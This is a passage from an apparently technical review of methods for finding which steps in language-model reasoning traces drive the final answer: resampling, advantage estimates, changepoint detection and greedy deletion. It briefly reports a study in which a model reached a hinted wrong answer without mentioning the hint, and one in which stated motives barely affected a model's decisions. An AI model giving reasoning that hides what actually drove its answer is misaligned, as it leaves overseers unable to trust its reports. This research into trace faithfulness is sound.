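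The number of times the idea returns is its resilience score. Macar and colleagues then compute a stricter importance measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It has the same form as counterfactual importance, but the runs without the sentence now include only those in which nothing similar appears at any later point:

D[ p(A′ | nothing similar to S appears from its position onwards) ‖ p(A) ].

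The resilience scores come from scenarios in which a model has to decide how to act, not from mathematics. The experiment used 20 traces from each of four open models and 100 continuations from every sentence. The different kinds of sentence had similar scores for ordinary counterfactual importance, but plans scored higher than the others on the stricter measure. Statements of the model's own motives stopped reappearing after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision, even though they can sound like the reason for it.

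The stricter measure is better suited to long traces with many corrections, but it has a selection problem. An idea has fewer chances to return in a short continuation, and it may also fail to return because the model has made some other error that makes the idea irrelevant. The runs that pass the filter may therefore differ from the others in more than the missing idea, and those differences may explain part of the measured effect.

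### Replacements the model would not write itself

Resampling produces on-policy replacements, whereas many other experiments use off-policy edits, such as the altered numbers in the tests by Scalena and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Macar and colleagues tested whether this difference affects the results by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, proposed a pause or an alternative, questioned the current approach, or raised consequences or ethical concerns. Researchers wrote some of these sentences by hand, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. They obtained the rest by sampling many candidates from the model itself at the point of insertion and keeping those with the intended meaning.

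In the decision scenarios, the three kinds of off-policy sentence usually had little effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases resampled arguments against a behaviour eliminated it completely. Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and just after each insertion. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 7 to 11 per cent of resampled sentences and 14 to 28 per cent of off-policy sentences.

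The pattern was different in mathematics. The table gives the immediate effect of insertions into traces on MATH problems. The average effect is a rating from 0 to 5.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Change of plan | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 |
| Another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% | 3.59 |
| Same model, different context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 3.54 |
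| Resampled at that point | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% | 3.84 |

Resampled sentences had the highest average rating, but the model also ignored them most often, and handwritten ones changed its plan most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. A handwritten "wait, is this right?" may also be close to what a reasoning model would write in a mathematics trace, so the edit may barely be off-policy. Macar and colleagues claim that off-policy insertions have small and unstable effects, but for these reasons they limit the claim to decision-making tasks.

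A failed attempt written by someone else may therefore affect a model differently from an abandoned branch of its own. The inserted sentences were also short and general, with no specific mistake or piece of mathematics, so they provide little evidence about the effect of inserting a whole wrong solution.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Looking for thought anchors works best when a few sentences determine the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues found that the influence of a hint built up gradually. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

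They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. Across all the traces, the word "wait" was 30 per cent less common with a hint than without one.

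In such a trace, every sentence may have a low importance score even though the trace as a whole leads the model to the wrong answer. A branch can therefore be harmful even if each of its sentences has a low score.

### Noise and cost

The number of continuations limits how small an effect resampling can detect. Du and colleagues calculate that, when the chance of a given outcome is near one half, comparing two sets of 50 continuations will detect a change of about 0.28 in that chance four times out of five. Detecting a change of 0.10 equally often would take about 392 continuations from each prefix. By the same formula, two sets of 100 can detect a change of about 0.20. Many of the effects that matter in a long trace are probably smaller than 0.20.

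Filtering by meaning makes the problem worse because it discards some of the continuations in one set. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. With ten continuations in one set and 100 in the other, the smallest change the test can reliably detect rises to about 0.46. Du and colleagues raise the same objection for cases where the model is nearly certain to write one thing. These cases include many routine calculations, so the test is least precise for the sentences it ranks as unimportant.

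Small samples also tend to inflate the KL divergence, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. This probably raises the scores of calculations more than those of plans, since fewer replacements for calculations pass the filter. The bias is therefore unlikely to explain why plans scored higher.

The comparison between kinds of sentence uses only ten problems. The twenty traces contain almost 3,000 sentences, but these are not independent observations, because sentences from the same trace share a question and much of their context. One unusual problem could noticeably change the averages.

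Resampling more traces would take a lot of computation. The prefix that ends with one sentence is also the prefix just before the next, so each set of continuations can be used in two comparisons. Even so, an average trace requires about 14,400 continuations, and those from early sentences can be thousands of tokens long. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works, and they suggest focusing on selected positions.

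They also spread the samples over more traces. In a test where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants, they generated 500 traces for each version of an application and sampled only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. The largest average effects were only a few percentage points, and 100 continuations from a single sentence would rarely be enough to detect effects that small. The test also showed that a simple correlation can be misleading. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no in 99 per cent of cases, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

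### Other models and other subjects

Bogdan and colleagues repeated their experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems, again with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Plans and doubts again scored above calculations and recalled facts. But DeepSeek trained both models on R1's output, so the similar results may come from the traces the models learned to imitate.

Du and colleagues provide a partial test on a newer family of models. They sampled 50 continuations from each step of traces by Qwen3-1.7B, mostly on competition problems, and looked for steps that changed the probability of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 0.10 in a lasting way. In correct traces, these changes were most common at steps of uncertainty management and active computation. The result for uncertainty management agrees with Bogdan and colleagues, but the result for active computation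 does not.

Model size may explain the difference. Qwen3-1.7B has about an eighth as many parameters as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and if it often gets calculations wrong, each correct one makes a correct answer more likely. Du and colleagues also divided traces at blank lines, so one step may contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, steps stating the final answer were the most likely to make a difference, although Bogdan and colleagues had found that such sentences mattered least.

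JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to legal reasoning in a five-day training project. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 18 invented criminal cases in which the evidence was ambiguous enough for repeated runs to produce both verdicts. Some sentences again had a far larger effect than others, but these mostly restated facts of the case. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that a verdict depends on weighing many facts, whereas mathematics requires more planning. The cases had no correct verdict, so the experiment could only identify sentences that changed the model's decision.

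## Measuring whether a step raises or lowers the chance of a correct answer

When a question has a known answer, continuations can also show whether a step helped or harmed. Du and colleagues measure this with three quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Let s be a prefix and a the step that the model writes next, and let a continuation earn a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of the prefix, V(s), is the chance that a continuation from s earns the reward. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same chance once the prefix also includes a. The advantage of the step is the difference:

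A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the invented train trace, "Wait, 3 on each side" has an advantage of +0.60, and step 1, where the misreading began, has one of −0.20. KL divergence is never negative, so its sign can't separate helpful steps from harmful ones.

The reward can instead be 1 whenever a continuation reaches the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong. Du and colleagues call this measure self-advantage and use it for most of their analysis. The two measures differ only for traces that end in a wrong answer. If the train model never corrects itself, and 15 and 30 are the only possible answers, "5 × 3 = 15" has a self-advantage of +0.10 and an advantage towards the correct answer of −0.10. With more possible answers, the two values may not be opposites, because a step can make the model's eventual wrong answer more likely and other wrong answers less likely without changing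 the chance of a correct one. Self-advantage helps to explain why a model gave its answer, but only the advantage towards the correct answer shows whether a branch improves accuracy.

### Why advantages average to zero

The value of a prefix is an average over everything the model might write next. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a after prefix s, then

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a), and therefore Σ π(a | s) × A(s, a) = 0.

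In the earlier version of the train example, 20 of 100 continuations from the misreading began with the correction, and 90 per cent of those succeeded, compared with 15 per cent of the other 80. The value after the misreading is therefore 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30, so the correction has an advantage of +0.60 and the alternatives have an average advantage of −0.15. Weighted by how often the model writes each, the advantages are +0.12 and −0.12, which sum to zero.

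A positive advantage means a step was better than what the model would typically have written at that point. It does not measure whether the step was better than writing nothing, so a typical step can have an advantage of zero even if the model would fail without any reasoning.

The value of a prefix is the chance that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there. Averaged over all of a model's traces, this value stays constant throughout the reasoning and equals the model's accuracy. The average can rise or fall only within a selected subset of traces. Bachmann and colleagues, who call the value of a prefix its "potential", prove that it never falls on average among traces that end correctly. By the same logic, it never rises on average among traces that end wrongly. A rising average among correct traces is therefore not evidence that longer reasoning makes a model more accurate.

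### Separating real changes from sampling noise

Du and colleagues estimate the value after every step from 50 continuations. If the true chance of success is p, the standard error of an estimate from n continuations is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With n = 50 sampled completions and a true chance of a correct answer of p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.07, so about 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 0.36 and 0.64. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating such an estimate as the true chance, because sampling again could give a different count of correct answers.

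An advantage is the difference between two estimates, which increases the standard error to 0.10. Near p = 0.5, about a third of the steps with no effect will therefore appear to change the chance of success by 0.10 or more, which could produce around a hundred false positives in a trace of 300 steps.

To reduce this noise, Du and colleagues assume that the value mostly stays level and changes in jumps. A changepoint algorithm divides the series of estimates into level stretches, with a penalty for each boundary it adds. They set the penalty so that noise creates a boundary in at most 2 per cent of simulated flat traces. The method can then pool all the continuations in a stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 continuations and a standard error of about 0.014.

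A step at a boundary counts as consequential if there is at least a 95 per cent probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1 in either direction, and if the change can be located at that one step from the data. With self-advantage, the algorithm found 17,310 boundaries, of which 10,061 met the first condition and 7,563 met both. The threshold of 0.1 is a choice, and smaller effects do not count, however certain they are.

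Most steps that pass the test have real effects. When Du and colleagues split the 50 continuations into two halves, 97 to 99 per cent of the consequential steps they found in one half were confirmed in the other. With a simple comparison of neighbouring estimates, only 10 to 36 per cent were. But the method misses many smaller effects. In simulations, it detected 96 per cent of jumps of 0.3, about three quarters of jumps of 0.2 and about half of jumps of 0.15.

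The method also handles gradual change badly. When the value rose steadily over five steps in a simulation, it attributed the rise to a single step in 81 per cent of cases. Du and colleagues estimate that up to 13 per cent of traces from their reasoning model contain gradual changes. A branch that goes wrong over several steps may therefore appear to have one decisive mistake.

### How rare consequential steps are

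Du and colleagues used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, which produces long reasoning traces, and a non-thinking mode, which produces shorter ones. With thinking off, each model wrote ten traces for each of 180 mathematics problems, ranging from school word problems to AIME. With thinking on, they tested only the 1.7-billion-parameter model, on half of the problem sets, and excluded traces of more than 600 steps to save computation. The length limit removed about a fifth of the thinking traces, probably including those with the most abandoned branches.

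About 2 per cent of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, compared with about 0.5 per cent with thinking on. Part of the difference comes from trace length. At these rates, a 100-step non-thinking trace has about two consequential steps, and a 300-step thinking trace has one or two.

These figures use self-advantage. Steps that changed the chance of a correct answer were even rarer, at about 0.5 per cent on most of the problem sets with thinking off and 0.2 per cent with it on. Much of the gap probably comes from problems the model can't solve. On these, the chance of a correct answer stays near zero whatever the model writes, while the chance of the wrong answer it ends up giving has to rise at some point.

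The wording of a step is a poor guide to whether it raises the chance of a correct answer, as two steps in a trace about a competition geometry problem show. Step 220 begins "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and it did not change the chance of reaching the trace's final answer, which was correct. Step 305 begins "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". It uncovered a sign error in that point's position and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. The chance measured after a step includes everything the step leads to, so it would already have risen at step 220 if that step had made the discovery more likely.

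In correct traces with thinking off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most often consequential steps. With thinking on, doubts ranked first on both sets of AIME problems, but calculations ranked first on the school word problems. These rankings count both large rises and large falls in the chance of a correct answer, so they show which kinds of step tend to change the answer, but not which kinds improve it.

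### Detours in traces that end correctly

Bachmann and colleagues studied larger models and measured whether the chance of a correct answer rose or fell during a trace. They divided correct traces into 20 pieces and estimated this chance after each piece, leaving out problems that the model always solved. They call a rise of more than 40 percentage points from one piece to the next an insight, unless it comes at the very end. A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, which may be spread over several pieces. The table gives the share of correct traces with at least one insight or tangent.

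| Model | Type | Insight, AIME 2024 | Tangent, AIME 2024 | Insight, MATH-500 | Tangent, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 62% | 9.5% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Ordinary | 37% | 40% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 55% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 36% | 18% | 28% | 35% |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models go on more tangents than ordinary models. The MATH-500 results support this, but on AIME 2024 the ordinary Llama model had more than twice as many tangents as Qwen3-32B.

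One example is a problem about the dimensions of a box. Qwen2.5-7B sets up the problem correctly, then tries a standard inequality between two kinds of average. The inequality is true but gives too loose a bound to solve the problem, and the chance of success falls sharply. The chance recovers when the model finds that two sides of the box must be equal, and rises again when it solves the resulting cubic equation. The trace succeeds despite the abandoned attempt at the inequality, which lowered the chance of success when the model began it.

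A drop like this measures how much entering a branch lowers the chance of a correct answer, compared with what the model would typically have done instead. The branch may do almost no further harm once the model has recovered, as in the train example.

Bachmann and colleagues also tested whether a model could avoid such detours. They built traces piece by piece, sampling several candidates for each piece and keeping the one that gave the highest chance of success. In their examples, that chance rose almost steadily and the reasoning was more concise than usual, so the model could solve these problems without a major detour. But choosing each piece required the correct answer, so a model could not use this procedure on a problem whose answer is unknown.

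### Traces that are likely to succeed from the start

Du and colleagues sorted whole traces by how the chance of a correct answer changed. They called the chance high when at least 32 of 50 continuations reached the correct answer, which makes it very likely the true chance is above one half.

| Pattern | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
| Gradual climb | Starts low and ends high, with no single step providing half of the rise |
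| Sudden climb | Starts low and ends high, with one step providing at least half of the rise |
| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but drops below the high level in between |
| Reached high but ends low | High at some point, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

Turning thinking on in the smallest model raised the share of traces with a high chance of a correct answer throughout from 24 to 61 per cent. With thinking off, this share rose from 25 per cent in the smallest model to 39 per cent in the largest. In both comparisons, the share of traces that never had a high chance fell by almost as much as the first share rose. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale improve accuracy mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", rather than because models recover more often partway through.

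A high value at the first step means that the model will probably reach the correct answer by reasoning. It may not have the answer yet, because the value is estimated from continuations in which the model writes out its full reasoning. If a model often misreads a question but reliably corrects itself, the values will be high throughout its traces, including those that contain the misreading. Forcing the model to answer immediately is a better test of what it could answer without further reasoning.

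Part of the result is also unavoidable, because the average value at the start equals the model's accuracy and so rises with any gain in accuracy. The more informative finding is that the gain came mostly from traces whose chance of success never dropped below the high level.

Du and colleagues also studied how models arrive at wrong answers, by measuring the chance of the wrong answer that each trace eventually gave. That chance was high throughout in only 1 to 3 per cent of wrong traces with thinking off, and in 12 per cent with thinking on. With thinking off, it climbed suddenly in about half of the wrong traces. With thinking on, it climbed gradually in 59 per cent and suddenly in only 24 per cent. A long trace can therefore go wrong without a single decisive mistake, much as the influence of a misleading hint built up gradually in the experiment by Macar and colleagues.

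### Steps the model would write anyway

A necessary step can have a small advantage. In the train example, "5 × 6 = 30" raises the chance of success by only 0.07, from 0.90 to 0.97. If 90 per cent of continuations from that point begin with this calculation, and the rest reach 30 only 27 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.90, but the chance is 0.70 higher with the calculation than without it.

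Du and colleagues prove the general relation. If A is the advantage of a step and π the probability that the model writes it, the difference between writing that step and writing something else is

A / (1 − π).

In this example, the ratio is 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70. A step's advantage gets closer to zero as the model becomes more certain to write it, even if every run without the step would fail. Counterfactual importance makes a similar comparison, but Du and colleagues did not test their version because it is hard to decide when two steps really differ.

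They do not consider this a flaw. In their view, a logically required step should have zero advantage if the model was certain to write it, because we learn nothing new from it about whether the model will succeed. This makes sense for finding the turning points in a trace. But deleting every step with zero advantage would be a mistake, since that could remove most of the calculation.

A flat value curve is ambiguous for the same reason. Du and colleagues also gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 personal stories and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. With the plain question, 58 per cent of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the question included an expert's opinion that the author was not in the wrong, only 15 per cent did. This opinion had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. But a necessary calculation that the model always gets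 right would produce the same flat curve.

A step can have a high advantage even if it is easy or poorly reasoned. Bachmann and colleagues describe a problem about a walk with a stop at a coffee shop. Setting up the equations and solving them for the walking speed did little to raise a small Qwen2.5 model's chance of a correct answer. Substituting the speed back to find the length of the stop raised it much more, though most people would find that step easier. In another example, Qwen3-0.6B followed an unproductive line of reasoning for most of the trace and then guessed the correct answer. The guess gets nearly all the credit because the value depends only on whether the final answer is right. Late rises of this kind appeared in 20 per cent of correct AIME 2024 traces from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but in none from Qwen3-32B.

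### Where failing traces go wrong

A wrong trace may contain an early mistake that the model could still have corrected, so the first error can come long before the point where success becomes unlikely. Two groups have each located one of these points.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in competition mathematics traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, with human checks. More than 85 per cent of the changes from a valid to an invalid step came in the first 30 per cent of the trace. The model typically then wrote a long stretch of coherent reasoning that built on the mistake. This extra text lengthens the trace, so the error also falls earlier as a share of the whole.

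Zhu and colleagues then restarted the model from the last valid step. In more than 20 per cent of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. These restarts removed the error, so they show that the model could have avoided it, but not that it could have recovered after making it.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the point where recovery became unlikely. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking on, and mostly sampled 8 or 16 continuations from each point they tested. They counted a trace as recoverable at a given point if its estimated chance of success was above 0.1 there or at any later point. The table breaks down 22,877 wrong traces from the smaller model.

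| Type of wrong trace | Share |
|---|---|
| Not recoverable even at the start | 55% |
| Recoverable at first, then lost partway | 39% |
| Still recoverable at the last point tested | 5% |

When the models lost a trace partway, the smaller one typically lost it 70 per cent of the way through and the larger one 75 per cent. This is compatible with the early errors that Zhu and colleagues found, because a model can make a mistake early and still have some chance of correcting it for most of the trace.

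The method of Subhnil and colleagues also tends to place the loss late. One success in eight continuations is enough to count the trace as recoverable at that point and every earlier one, so a lucky run can make the loss appear later than it was. The chance of success was usually already low just before the loss, which suggests that many of these traces had been declining for some time. The first category may also be too large, because Subhnil and colleagues stopped each continuation after 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000. Some continuations may have failed only because they reached this limit.

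*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) points out that retrying can help when a model was unlucky, but is wasteful when the model keeps following the same wrong line of reasoning. In some of those cases, the model can still reach the answer if something pushes it to try a different line of reasoning.

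## Deleting steps to find how little of a trace is enough

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes or corrupts some steps of a finished trace, leaves the others unchanged, and makes the model answer from what remains. If the answer is still correct, the removed or corrupted steps are removable. Unlike in resampling, the model can't write the missing steps again, and the experimenter can remove a step from the middle of a trace while keeping the text that came after it.

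Keeping the later text makes the results harder to interpret. If an experimenter deleted the first three steps of the train example, including the correction, the model would almost certainly still answer 30, because step 4 contains "5 × 6 = 30".

### Scores for single steps

Yu and colleagues turn their definitions of sufficiency and necessity into scores. Let y be the correct answer and A the answer the model gives. The probability of sufficiency of a chain of steps S is

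PS = P(A = y with chain S | A ≠ y with the original chain),

and the probability of necessity of one step sₜ in a successful chain is

PN = P(A ≠ y with sₜ corrupted and the later steps rewritten | A = y with chain S).

Both definitions compare what happened in a run with what would have happened under a different chain. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same run, so Yu and colleagues use the probability that S gives the correct answer and the altered chain gives a wrong one. If S always leads to the correct answer, this probability equals 1 − P(A = y with sₜ corrupted), which an experimenter can estimate by sampling continuations. In the train example, 15 per cent of the continuations that began without the correction in step 3 reached 30, so step 3 scores 0.85 under the same assumption.

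Their method drops every step whose score falls below a threshold. It cut DeepSeek-R1's traces from an average of about 30 steps to 6 on MATH-500, and from 158 to 68 on AIME. Accuracy on AIME rose from 79 to 93 per cent, but the method takes the correct answer as an input, so a model could not use it to get the same gain on a question whose answer is unknown. Because the model rewrites the later steps, a low score means it can find another way to the answer, though the existing trace might still fail without that step.

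Zhao and colleagues object that this measure leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Their True-Thinking Score averages the results of their two tests, one with the earlier steps intact and one with the numbers in those steps altered:

TTS(s) = ½ (|effect of s after intact steps| + |effect of s after altered steps|)

Each effect is how much altering step s changes the probability of the model's original final answer when the model must answer right after s. Zhao and colleagues alter a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or by deleting it if it contains no numbers.

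The check at the end of the train trace, "30 doors over 5 cars is 6 per car", is an example. The probabilities below are invented.

| Earlier steps | Chance of 30 with the check intact | Chance of 30 with the check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31, compared with 0.02 from the intact context alone.

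Most steps score close to zero. In AIME traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average score was about 0.03, and 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3. On MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of those from Kimi-K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative, and most of them were calculations.

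"Decorative" is too strong a word for many early steps, because the score is based on forced answers, and steps that set out a plan tend to score low on that basis. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. Like the KL divergence, the score doesn't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues then used the score to shorten traces. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its MATH traces, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. They also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened by removing low-scoring steps. On new MATH problems, its traces fell from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that were not in the training data, its traces became a fifth shorter and its accuracy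 rose from 76 to 87 per cent.

The fine-tuning result is better evidence than the deletions, because the model had to find each solution while writing the shorter trace. But Zhao and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained on the same traces at full length, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra training.

### The sentence that states the answer

High-scoring steps tend to come late in a trace, so deleting them may mainly remove the sentence that states the result. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) measured how much that sentence contributes. They had models write a trace about a set of text passages, then changed the stored trace and asked for a short answer. Some conditions kept a random half of the steps, only the last line, or everything except the last line. Others left the trace empty or, to control for the mere presence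 of text, replaced it with a trace of similar length about another question.

Replacing the trace with a placeholder lowered accuracy for all six models in the main comparison. With only the last line of the trace, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2 percentage points of their accuracy with the full trace, and removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. The models also copied errors from the trace. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage made 40 to 64 per cent of previously correct answers wrong, even though the models still had access to all the passages.

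These questions require combining two to four facts, and the traces are short. In a long derivation, the lines that don't state the answer may contribute more. Even so, a deletion test that keeps the line with the answer mostly measures whether the model can copy that answer.

The same experiments also show that the drop in accuracy after deleting a trace does not measure how far the model would trust the trace if it were wrong. Li and colleagues edited some passages so that the trace supported one answer and the passages another. In one setting, the model continued from the trace as its own thinking. In the other, it received the trace and then the passages in a new request. Without a conflict, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in both settings on one of the two sets of questions. With a conflict, the model followed the passages in 24 per cent of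 cases when it continued from the trace, but in 78 per cent when it received a new request.

### Greedy deletion

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) dealt with the copying problem by removing answer-stating sentences before the deletion test. They studied five open models (gpt-oss-20b, three sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen, and OLMo-3-7B-Think) on problems from MATH-500 and from HARP, a collection of several thousand competition problems. They treated each sentence as a step and looked for a core, the smallest set of steps that meets two conditions.

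The condition called sufficiency is that at least four of five forced answers from the retained steps are correct. This alone would allow a trace that consists of "The answer is 30", so they added a condition called attainability, which requires the retained text to be reasonably likely given the question. They measure this with perplexity (PPL), which is low when a model finds each successive token easy to predict:

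attainability = 1 − (PPL of the retained steps − PPL of the full trace) / (PPL of the bare answer − PPL of the full trace)

Suppose the perplexity is 2 with the full trace, 52 with the bare answer and 7 with the retained steps. Attainability is then 1 − (7 − 2)/(52 − 2) = 0.9, which is above the required 0.8.

The experiment had four stages:

1. Keep the problems that the model solved with its trace but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without it.
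2. Delete every shortcut step, meaning a sentence that announces an answer or is enough by itself to produce the correct one. Discard the trace if the remaining steps are no longer sufficient.
3. Cut the trace at the earliest point where it meets both conditions. This is the sufficient prefix.
4. Try deleting one step at a time, and restore the step if either condition fails. Stop when no single step can go.

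Shortcut steps are common. One gpt-oss-20b trace, about the smallest product of two numbers from a short list, gives the answer −21 more than six times. Removing these steps often left too little to support the answer, which ruled out 95 of the 330 remaining MATH-500 traces from gpt-oss-20b and 170 of the 291 from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The train trace would also be ruled out, because steps 4 and 5 both contain the answer and without them the model gives 30 in only 40 per cent of forced answers. The results therefore come from traces that still supported the answer after the sentences stating it were removed, and these traces may be unusually redundant.

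The last stage needs an order for trying deletions, because a trace of 100 steps has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test. Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways to choose the order. The activation-based method measures how strongly small changes to the model's internal representation of a step would affect the probabilities of the words in later steps. It discards steps with little influence on the answer, then tries deleting the rest, starting with the least influential. The second method uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which steps to discard and how to order the rest, based on the text of the trace. The third tries deleting steps in random order. The table shows the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix.

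| Model | HARP, activations | HARP, random | HARP, language model | MATH-500, activations | MATH-500, random | MATH-500, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
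| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Activation-based cores took up 18 to 31 per cent of the prefix, random ones 22 to 33 per cent, and the language model's 31 to 43 per cent. The prefix averaged 34 to 64 per cent of the trace, so the activation-based cores made up roughly 7 to 19 per cent of the full trace.

### Why a random order does so well

The activation-based order does better than the random order by only 2 to 4 percentage points in nine of the ten comparisons, and does worse in the tenth, although Nikankin and colleagues emphasise its advantage. A random order uses no information about the steps, but it works because the procedure tests every deletion and reverses those that break the answer. This search can still remove between two thirds and four fifths of the prefix, which suggests that these traces contain a lot of duplicated support for the answer.

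Many traces probably contain several cores, or sets of steps from which nothing more can be deleted. The cores that the three methods produce differ too much in size for each trace to have only one, because every order of deletion would then end at the same core. Suppose a longer version of the train trace contains both "6 per car" and "15 doors on the left and 15 on the right". An experimenter can delete either of these, but not both.

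The language model's poor result may have a similar explanation. It probably preserved a coherent argument, in which each sentence depends on the others. Greedy deletion then stops early because no single sentence can be removed, even though a shorter set elsewhere in the trace would have been enough. Because the search removes one step at a time, it doesn't guarantee that the set it ends with is the smallest possible.

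Deleting a single step from a complete trace rarely had a meaningful effect. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same when they replaced the step with filler or a paraphrase, or averaged its internal representation over unrelated contexts. They attribute this to redundancy. A researcher who tested steps only one at a time could therefore conclude that almost none of them matter, even though the model could not solve most of these problems if all of them were deleted.

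Sampling noise probably makes the cores look a little too small. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly from a set of steps, at least four of five forced answers will be correct about a third of the time. The procedure runs this test after every attempted deletion and retries some steps it had restored, so a harmful deletion has several chances to pass. Some cores are therefore likely to be less reliable than the 80 per cent threshold implies.

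### Minimal cores in shorter traces

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, ran a similar search with GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. They define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's own answer, correct or not. Greedy deletion removed an average of 46 per cent of the steps, and the answer stayed the same in 86 per cent of cases. The procedure is supposed to accept a deletion only if the answer stays the same, so the other 14 per cent may be cases where the model gave a different answer when it answered again.

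The removable share is smaller than in the experiment by Nikankin and colleagues, which used very different traces. The traces here average about ten steps, even on AIME problems, where the full reasoning traces in other studies run to hundreds, so they have little room for abandoned attempts. Step size also matters. When Chowdhury and Manocha divided the traces into sentences, 51 per cent were removable, compared with 33 per cent when they divided them into paragraphs. The removable share also fell with difficulty, from 58 per cent of steps on easy questions to 34 per cent on hard ones.

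They also tested random deletion, but without checking the answer after each step:

| Steps removed | Same answer, random without checks | Same answer, least necessary first | Same answer, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 57% | 77% | 84% |
| 50 per cent | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The middle method scored each step's necessity once, by deleting only that step, and then removed the lowest-scoring steps. It did worse than greedy deletion, probably because it can remove two steps that each seem unnecessary only because the other is present. Random deletion did far worse here than in the experiment by Nikankin and colleagues, where the procedure reversed every harmful deletion. A large part of a trace can be removed, but the result depends heavily on which steps are removed together.

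When one model answered from another's core, it gave the original answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the full trace and 64 per cent for a random selection of the same length. A core therefore contains information about the problem that does not depend on the model that wrote it.

### Steps that are removable only in hindsight

The experiments establish that a model can often answer from a small part of a finished trace. It does not follow that the model could have written only that part. A deletion test measures

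P(correct | step deleted, later text kept),

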